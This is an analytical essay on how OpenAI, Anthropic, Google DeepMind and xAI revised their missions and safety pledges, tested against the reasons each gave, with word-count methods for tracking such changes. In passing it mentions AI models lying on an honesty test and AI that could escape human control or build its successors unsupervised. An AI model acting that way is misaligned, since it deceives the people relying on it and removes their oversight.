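Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University who studies non-profit accountability, noticed the deletion in the return for 2024, published in November 2025. He believes it signals that OpenAI now puts profit above product safety. The wording is weak evidence for this, because the remaining sentence is nearly identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI may have just replaced an old text with its usual one.

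Ebrahim's second argument is better. He thinks it will be hard to hold the boards responsible for safety if their stated mission never mentions it. The old filing at least made claims an auditor could examine, such as that OpenAI deployed its technology responsibly and spread the benefits widely. "Benefits all of humanity" has no date or quantity, and almost any successful product could satisfy it. The 2024 text is a weaker statement of purpose than the one it replaced, whatever the motive for the edit.

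Gioino presents OpenAI's statement that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" as the company's explanation. OpenAI wrote that in December 2024, eleven months before the filing appeared, about a rephrasing it dates to 2019. The statement doesn't explain why OpenAI added the word "safely" to its filings in 2022 or why it later removed it.

### Rivals and the promise to stop competing

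The fear that led to OpenAI's founding was about a real program, unlike the American fear of a German bomb. Google owned DeepMind, a laboratory openly trying to build general AI. In February 2016, Musk wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." He thought DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

To keep this rivalry from turning into a reckless race, OpenAI promised in the Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Few programs have published a stopping condition this clear. In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such a project even if OpenAI's own investors got nothing, and in 2023 it still listed the promise among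 its safeguards.

The promise names no one outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious or how close it is to building AGI. It also doesn't apply while OpenAI is ahead, which is when a decision to slow down would matter most.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five new principles, which don't include the Charter's promise to step aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the old promise, since it could cover the whole industry, but it has no defined trigger and doesn't commit OpenAI to stop. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. The company's position is less clear, because the Charter was still on its website in June, when OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide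 its work.

The promise suits a race between two laboratories, but if six are close together and one stops to help another, four others are still racing. That is a good argument for dropping the promise. In May 2025 Altman gave a similar reason for abolishing the profit cap, which he said had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate. He did not give that reason for dropping the promise in April 2026, although one of his new principles was to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The new text is a weak replacement until OpenAI explains the omission or restores a trigger for stopping.

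OpenAI's fear of concentrated power has survived in a different form. In 2015 the danger was Google, and in 2026 it was "a small handful of companies" controlling superintelligence, a group that would presumably include OpenAI. OpenAI says its own progress helped create today's competition. If so, it weakened the monopoly it feared but also intensified the race it warned about in the Charter. Whether the founders' main reason still supports the work depends on whether one more leading developer now spreads power or mostly speeds up the race, which can't be determined from the company's documents.

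### The argument from surplus computing power

In 2023 Altman also argued that moving early could be safer. If AI researchers wait while factories keep making chips, computing power accumulates, and whoever learns how to build AGI can immediately run it at enormous scale. Researchers call this unused capacity a "compute overhang". If developers advance steadily instead, they use the chips as they arrive, and society sees each improvement before the next. The discussion thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes a passage in which he favoured AGI arriving soon but developing slowly, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

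Readers in the thread disagreed about whether this works even in theory. One pointed out that in 2023 developers could still have spent far more on computing than they did, so there would be plenty of spare capacity even if AGI arrived early. Another suspected that Altman had found a justification for what he already wanted to do. A later commenter gave the best evidence for that suspicion by noting that Altman was raising money to manufacture AI chips, which is an odd thing to do if he feared a surplus of computing power.

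The build-out since then has been much larger. Altman wrote in May 2025 that serving everyone required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. In the 2026 principles he acknowledged that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and pushing for data centers around the world look weird.

The build-out doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 argument, because an overhang is capacity that nobody is using, and OpenAI uses what it buys. But it makes any later pause more dangerous unless the pause covers chips as well, and Altman wrote in the same 2023 post that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's stock of AI chips would double every year without the build-out and triples with it. If developers paused for three years while the factories kept going, they would return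 to 27 times as much computing power instead of eight.

Altman's reason for the data centers in 2026 was "universal prosperity", a future in which cheap AI gives everyone an excellent life. Demand for the product is real. ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users by the end of 2024, most on the free version, and he says OpenAI has had to limit how much people use its systems. But the earlier argument was meant to show that speed would be safe, and the promise of prosperity is a weak replacement because it doesn't show that. OpenAI could improve it by estimating how much the extra capacity adds to the risk and saying what result would make it build less.

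### The 2025 restructuring

In autumn 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt if the company did not change its legal structure. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) gives the deadline as two years. It also reports that nine of the eleven founders had left or gone on long leave by late 2024. It concludes that the non-profit mission helped OpenAI recruit its early researchers and that the pursuit of profit later pushed the mission aside. The departures fit that conclusion, but people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons.

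In December 2024, OpenAI argued in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that its mission was unchanged but cost more than anyone had imagined, and that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares. It proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The corporation would run its own operations, and the non-profit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

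The argument about cost is partly right, as the emails from 2017 show. But estimates of the total have grown from $100 million in 2015 to about $10 billion in 2019 and hundreds of billions in 2025. At Shoreham, the growing bill was a reason to distrust the next estimate. OpenAI's goal has grown too, because the latest figure includes serving AI to the whole world. OpenAI now thinks of its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". The 2015 mission could in principle have ended when someone built AGI and shared it, but a continuous objective has no end point and can justify raising any amount of money.

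OpenAI changed the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and announced in May that the non-profit would keep control (OpenAI, 2025). In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) reported in October that the restructuring was complete and that the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion. The foundation planned to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's dangers.

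The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints every director of the business, and its safety committee can halt a release. Ebrahim describes these powers himself, so he overstates the loss when he writes that the Foundation has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. He is more persuasive when he notes that all but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they mostly oversee themselves. Whether the non-profit controls the company will remain unclear until there is evidence of how the committee acts when stopping a product would cost a great deal of money.

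Ending the profit cap is easier to judge. Suppose the caps on all investors and employees added up to an invented figure of $200 billion. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received $800 billion under the old rules, but would receive $260 billion with its current 26 percent of the shares. If the company paid out only $200 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules, but would now receive $52 billion. The new arrangement is better for the non-profit if payouts total less than about $270 billion and worse if they total more, leaving aside its right to some extra shares if the company's value reaches a set level. In 2019 OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. If that forecast is right, the non-profit gave up most of the value the cap was meant to reserve for it.

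OpenAI had a second reason for the cap. In 2023 it said that limited returns left it with no incentive to chase unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Altman's 2025 explanation for ending the cap, that there are now many AGI companies, addresses the fear of a single winner but not this incentive, which more rivals would probably strengthen. His explanation is therefore a weak replacement for the original reasoning, even if OpenAI did need the capital.

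### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He asked for Altman's removal from the board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

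On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on the accusations. The verdict is therefore not evidence either way about whether OpenAI abandoned its purpose. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge told the court there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

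Musk was also poorly placed to defend the founding purpose. He owned a competitor by the time he sued, and in September 2017 he had registered a for-profit company as OpenAI's proposed new form. OpenAI says he wanted majority ownership and full control of that company.

Elon Musk had three years to sue, and the jury decided that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). OpenAI changed in stages over many years and announced most of them. A donor who waits for conclusive proof and treats each stage as too small to fight over may find that the deadline passed several stages before the total change seemed large enough to contest.

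## Tracing the reasons given by Anthropic, Google and xAI

OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. In 2021, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic after disagreements about OpenAI's direction. In 2023, Elon Musk founded xAI to compete with OpenAI and Google. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all argued that other people would build powerful AI anyway, so a careful developer should be at the front.

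A company can change its purpose or a promise about how it will pursue that purpose, and a changed promise can matter more to outsiders. Suppose the fever institute still makes its vaccine but no longer requires staff to work behind sealed doors. Its purpose is the same, but the families next door are in more danger.

### The argument that others will build it anyway

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He writes that he helped found the company on the theory that a careful developer could make the total risk from AI lower than it would otherwise be. Musk sounded less sure in July 2023, when he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so xAI would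 try to build it well.

The argument depends on three premises.

| Premise | What would refute it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are close | A lead of several years, or an agreement under which rivals verifiably stop | Anyone who can test released models, though not unreleased ones |
| Rivals are less careful | Tests in which rivals' safeguards work as well or better | Evaluators with access to several companies |
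| A careful company at the front reduces total harm | Evidence that it speeds rivals up more than it improves their safety | Nobody directly, since it means comparing the world with one where the company does not exist |

The first premise has the best support, at least within the United States. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

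The second premise can't be true for everyone who relies on it, because only one company can be the most careful. It should also become less true if a careful company succeeds in raising other companies' standards. Amodei hopes to do this through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks for managing catastrophic risks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023. If those frameworks have made rivals much safer, the world gains less from having Anthropic in front. The second premise survives if the frameworks have barely changed what rivals do, but that would mean the Race to the Top has achieved little.

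The third premise is the hardest to test. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can push others towards better safety to some extent without leading. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

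Suppose, with invented numbers, that whichever existing developer builds powerful AI first has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. A more careful company, with a 6 percent chance, joins them and has a one-in-three chance of being first. If the others hurry in response and their risk rises to 11 percent, the overall risk falls to about 9.3 percent, but if their risk rises to 13 percent, the overall risk rises to about 10.7 percent. The newcomer does more harm than good once the others' risk passes 12 percent, and nobody knows how to measure such a small difference.

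Acting on the argument also makes its first premise more true, because each new company becomes another close rival to the existing ones, as OpenAI did to DeepMind. This weakens the claim that the race would have been just as close without the new companies, though the argument could still be right for a company deciding what to do today.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared essays that Amodei and Sam Altman published in autumn 2024 and found that both have the same structure, presenting advanced AI as historically inevitable and the writer's own kind of company as necessary for a good outcome. Barkett thinks such essays make other futures, such as slower development, hard to imagine. That fits Amodei's 2026 essay less well, since he considers a pause and gives reasons against it. The similarity between the 2024 essays is a good reason to ask for evidence that advanced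 AI is inevitable, but companies in the same position could also agree because they are right.

### Whether there is a race with China

A single American law could bind all the American companies, so the claim that nobody can stop depends heavily on China. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Some Chinese companies have similar ambitions. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

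The Chinese government's published plans put more weight on using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government can publish one plan and follow another, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons, but the claim that China is racing for superintelligence needs evidence beyond its interest in AI.

As with the missile gap, ability and intention are separate questions. Chinese models that trail by 6 to 12 months are evidence of ability but much weaker evidence of intention, since a company can stay close by learning from published methods and released models while its government cares mainly about using AI in factories and hospitals. Following Belfield's advice therefore requires evidence of both.

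Two countries can also both race when racing is bad for each of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 to a country, coming second is worth 20, and losing control of AI is worth −200 to each. One country is already racing, which creates a 25 percent chance of that disaster. If the other goes slowly and comes second, its average result is −35. If it races too, it has an even chance of winning, but the danger increases for both. Racing is the better choice only if the chance of disaster stays below about 37 percent. Knowing that a rival is racing therefore isn't enough to decide whether to race.

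Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is short but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race.

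The two men therefore disagree mainly about how long safety work will take and whether China would accept a deal. Amodei also wants coordination with China, and he welcomes the hotline the White House has set up with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is weak evidence that a deal to slow down is possible, because Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles.

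### Anthropic's purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to state a public purpose in its incorporation papers. Willison (2026) compared versions of these papers that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In the 2021 version, the purpose was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 replaces that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

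The edit changes very little. Anthropic's purpose included building advanced AI from the start, whereas OpenAI added that goal later in its tax filings. But both versions of Anthropic's purpose are so broad that hardly any event could show that the company had failed.

*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, made claims that evidence could refute. It said that AI might have an enormous effect within a decade, that nobody knew how to train powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models. The last claim is the reason for running a company that builds such models. It has become somewhat weaker, because Anthropic now works with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. If outsiders can do good safety research this way, they still need a frontier developer to give them access, but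 they don't need to own one.

Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it did not want to speed up progress in AI's abilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until the gap between Claude and other public models was smaller. Its purpose is the same, but it no longer shows that form of restraint and now sells some of the most capable models available.

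Anthropic told investors something different at about the same time. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Amodei's estimate that rivals are a few months apart counts against that prediction, though its supporters could say that the decisive lead is still to come. An outsider should record both documents, because the reason Anthropic gave the public, that it doesn't want to accelerate AI, is in tension with the reason it gave investors, that it expects an unbeatable lead.

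### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company needed stricter safeguards before going further. Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pause development and release if the safeguards were not ready, which made it a stopping condition. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

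Anthropic (2026) explained the change by listing which of its hopes for the policy had come true. The rules had pushed its staff to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. But the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high, either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also unclear, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish.

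Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the American government had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND, for example, considers it "currently not possible" to meet its highest security standard, which would protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the central argument for the change. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic gave up the promise based on a forecast, adding that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

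The argument predates 2026. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy already had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The policy's second version widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since it did not invent the reason when the promise became inconvenient. But it is unclear why the company had to remove a promise that already had an exception for this case.

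Williams and Freund reasonably answer that to use the clause, Anthropic would have had to argue that its model added little risk beyond what rivals were already creating, and would have been tempted to argue this even when it was false. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, then came to think that honesty about limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, and it must now publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

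The commitments that replaced the promise are weaker than the argument for changing it. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, or if it has strong evidence that all such competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Amodei estimates that the first situation is rare, and the second condition isn't met if even one close rival is careless about safety. In the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay.

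Williams and Freund also think that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. One of Anthropic's reasons, the hostile political climate, weakened during 2026. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord that encouraged the whole industry to accept evaluators like Anthropic's. If governments continue in this direction, Anthropic will have less reason to do without a firm commitment. Outsiders should check whether it restores one, and checking once a year may not be enough, because Anthropic's list of policy versions shows three further revisions between 2 April and 26 May.

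### The six-week delay

In February, an executive had defended the new policy by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation.

Nine months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" in such a close race.

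Lifland's group estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The company's experiment of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI's abilities could have a larger effect. If Anthropic continued it throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

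These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect of the six weeks. They also measure the delay to powerful AI, which was not Anthropic's main aim. A company that pauses to fix its security may become much harder to steal from even if the pause barely changes when powerful AI arrives. One reader of StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from work on AI's abilities to safety, which may matter more than the training date.

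The delay is therefore good evidence that a company can slow part of its own work without waiting for regulation, though it does little to show that one company can slow the field. In January, outsiders can test Amodei's reason by asking what security and alignment standard the new model had to meet, who checked the model, and whether Anthropic would have waited longer if the model had fallen short.

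Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible, "we would stop". In *Core Views*, the company similarly said that in the most pessimistic case its role would be to show that safety methods were failing and to raise the alarm. Both stopping conditions sound sincere, but they depend on the company's own opinion. Anthropic could make them testable by naming two or three experimental results that would change its mind.

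### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, and that the share sale raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion.

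The signatories agree more about Anthropic than about whether, or how fast, AI should be developed. They include people who want to halt AI development, people who want it to go as fast as possible, and a co-founder of xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, has advised xAI. These disagreements and ties don't make the charges false, but they make the number of signatures poor evidence for any particular alternative.

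The charge about the pause promise is mostly accurate. The signatories wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", but the company published the new policy with a long explanation. Williams and Freund make the better criticism that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was binding, although the escape clause made it conditional.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to soften a bill on catastrophic AI risks, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a narrower bill that became law.

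Amodei's essay, published twelve days after the statement, partly answers the charge about self-improvement. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he describes a spectrum from AI that writes code to AI that builds its successors without any human understanding. He calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to allow the second. Anthropic could therefore honestly sell investors on the first while opposing the second. But a company moves along that spectrum as AI does more of its research each year, so the answer is convincing only if Anthropic says in advance where it will stop.

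### Google and weapons

DeepMind's founders started the company in London in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. One of them, Shane Legg, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, which gave DeepMind far more computing power. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said afterwards that one condition of the sale barred the use of its technology for military or intelligence work. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board but never publicly named its members. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for more independence and that Google had refused.

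DeepMind's stated purpose has changed only slightly. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its own AI group to form Google DeepMind, which now describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. The promise about military work changed much more, and in stages.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It also said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The promise was already narrower than the condition Hassabis had described, which excluded all military work.

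On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that no longer listed forbidden uses. Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that there was now a global competition to lead it. They wrote that democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and human rights, and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

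This reason was not new either. In 2018 and 2019 American military leaders had criticised Google for refusing to help the Pentagon while doing business in China. The argument is a serious one for some military work, since a country may need AI to defend itself, but it doesn't explain why Google had to drop both promises. If democracies should lead because they respect human rights, a company has more reason to keep a ban on abusive surveillance. Google could have kept that ban and narrowed the one on weapons, for example by allowing defensive systems. The new principles still refer to international law and human rights, but without a list of forbidden uses, outsiders will find it harder to show that Google has broken them.

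The Pentagon also gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, so Google is not the only one doing military work. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic kept that promise despite serious consequences in the same week that it removed its promise about pausing. This is a good reason to judge each promise separately rather than decide whether a company is trustworthy overall.

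### xAI and SpaceX

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training their largest models for six months. When he announced the company that July, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. His safety argument was that a very curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. Researchers could test that premise, for instance by checking whether models trained to be more curious treat people better. The company's goal is almost impossible to fail at, since any progress in physics or chatbots could count towards it.

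xAI began as a benefit corporation, with a legal duty to consider society much like Anthropic's. It gave up that status by May 2024. It did not announce the change, and the public learned of it about fifteen months later from CNBC. In February 2024 Musk had sued OpenAI over a similar change. The two cases differ in an important way, because xAI had not taken charitable donations. But giving up a legal duty is a clearer change than editing a mission statement, and in this case there is no stated reason to test.

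The company then changed owners twice, though Musk controlled it throughout. In March 2025 it merged with his social network, X, and in February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it. Musk justified the second deal by saying that AI would soon need more electricity than the Earth could easily supply, so companies would have to put data centers in orbit. He estimated that within two to three years, space would be the cheapest place to run AI.

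xAI does better than its rivals on one test because its reason includes a quantity and a date. The prediction will have been wrong if data centers on the ground are still cheaper in early 2029. The reason does worse on timing and alternatives. It suits a rocket company that needs customers for its launches and an AI company that needs money, and xAI could have bought launches from SpaceX without becoming part of it. The two businesses now help justify each other, as the Space Shuttle and the space station did, so an outsider should ask whether orbital data centers would make sense to a buyer who owned neither business.

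xAI's promises about safety are also fairly specific. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said it would finish it within three months, but it took until August. The final version set a target for its models to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. An outsider can check that number easily, but a model could meet the target and still lie very often.

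The table applies the same questions to the main promise that each company gave up.

| | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in purpose | Almost none | Slight, from solving intelligence to benefiting humanity | None in wording, though it now includes data centers in space |
| Promise given up | To pause if safeguards are not ready | Not to build weapons or abusive surveillance tools | A legal duty to consider society |
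| Reason given | Careless rivals would carry on | Democracies should lead in AI | None announced |
| Earlier use of that reason | In the 2023 escape clause | By military leaders in 2018 | Not applicable |
| When the public learned | The same day | The same day | About fifteen months later |
| What would justify restoring it | Rules that bind all close rivals | An agreement among major powers on military AI | Nothing stated |

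## Measuring change in an organization's own words

OpenAI has published hundreds of articles, so someone who wants to show that it has abandoned safety can find quotations to support that, and so can someone who wants to show the opposite. An outsider has less room to pick convenient quotations if they measure every document of one kind, using rules they set in advance. The procedure has six steps:

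1. Choose documents of the same kind, such as annual reports or tax filings.
2. Save a dated copy of each one.
3. Compare successive versions line by line.
4. Count chosen terms per document or per thousand words.
5. Compare meanings with text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers.
6. Have people classify a sample of passages without seeing the dates.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, applied several of these steps to OpenAI. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted as one, and added up the mentions for each year. The table gives their counts for nine terms in the web articles.

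| Term | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0 | 13 | 16 | 30 | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| policy | 0 | 11 | 143 | 83 | 27 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| alignment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
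| responsible | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| governance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| trustworthy | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 32 | 51 | 24 |
| ethics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| benefit humanity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 10 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a related word. The researchers conclude that OpenAI recast ethics in the narrower terms of safety and risk. They call this "ethics washing", talk of ethics that protects a company's reputation without restricting what it does. The counts support the claim about language much better than the charge of ethics washing, because a company can prefer the word "safety" and still behave well.

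### Saving and comparing copies

The zero for "safe" in 2015 is odd, because OpenAI's founding announcement originally contained the word "safely". The researchers probably collected the article after OpenAI had removed the word, though their software may have missed it. They describe their collection as a snapshot rather than a complete archive. Their figures for early years therefore reflect the articles as they appeared years later, including any edits and leaving out any articles OpenAI had deleted.

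The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of many web pages. Wilfley and her colleagues used it for spot checks and found that OpenAI had moved one article, "Planning for AGI and beyond", from the category "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". But the archive has gaps. *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020* (Nost, Gehrke and colleagues, 2021) began with about 40,000 pages, but only 9,144 met the study's requirements, chiefly that the archive had copies from both early 2016 and early 2020. The researchers chose early 2016 because some staff had begun avoiding climate language straight after Donald Trump's election that November. Someone who starts saving pages when a new leader takes over may already have missed the first edits.

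Git, a tool used by programmers, stores successive versions of a file and marks every addition and deletion. Willison used it on the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings, giving each version a false date so that the edits would appear in order. This works well for a short text that an organization has to submit every year, but less well when a promise appears in several documents. For example, OpenAI's 2026 principles omit its promise to stop competing with a safer rival, but its Charter still contained that promise. An outsider should check the other documents before recording a deletion as a withdrawn promise.

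Some deletions also have innocent explanations. In 2017 the National Park Service alarmed scientists by taking 92 parks' climate plans off its website, but it restored them after making them accessible to disabled readers.

### Did OpenAI talk more about safety in 2024?

Mentions of "safe" in OpenAI's web articles rose 79 percent, from 384 in 2023 to 687 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of such words in the mission statement in its tax filings fell from two to zero.

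The first figure means little without the total amount of text OpenAI published each year, which Wilfley and her colleagues do not give. If OpenAI published 79 percent more text in 2024 than in 2023, it used the word at the same rate in both years. If it published 400,000 words in 2023 and 800,000 in 2024, to use invented totals, the rate would have fallen from 0.96 to 0.86 mentions per thousand words, even though the raw count rose by 79 percent.

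If OpenAI had simply published more of everything, all nine terms in the table should have risen by about the same proportion. But "risk" rose by 90 percent, while "governance" and "responsible" each fell by more than 40 percent. "Safe" made up 45 percent of all mentions in the table in 2023 and 51 percent in 2024. This suggests a modest shift towards the language of safety, much smaller than the raw count implies. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose these terms to study ethics, not to sample everything OpenAI writes about.

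A few long articles could also account for much of the rise. Counting the articles that use a word at least once, as well as the total mentions, would show whether the increase was widespread. OpenAI put 13 news articles in its "Safety" category in 2023 and 10 in 2024, so by that measure its attention to safety fell slightly. The 2025 figure covers only seven months, and at the same pace the full year would have reached about 550.

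Dividing a term count by the number of words corrects for growth in an organization's output, as long as the documents stay the same kind. Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, counted 39 climate and energy terms in the companies' annual reports and divided by each report's length. ExxonMobil's figures came out too high because the researchers had only its short summary reports for every year except 2020, and summaries leave out most of the routine text that would lower the rate.

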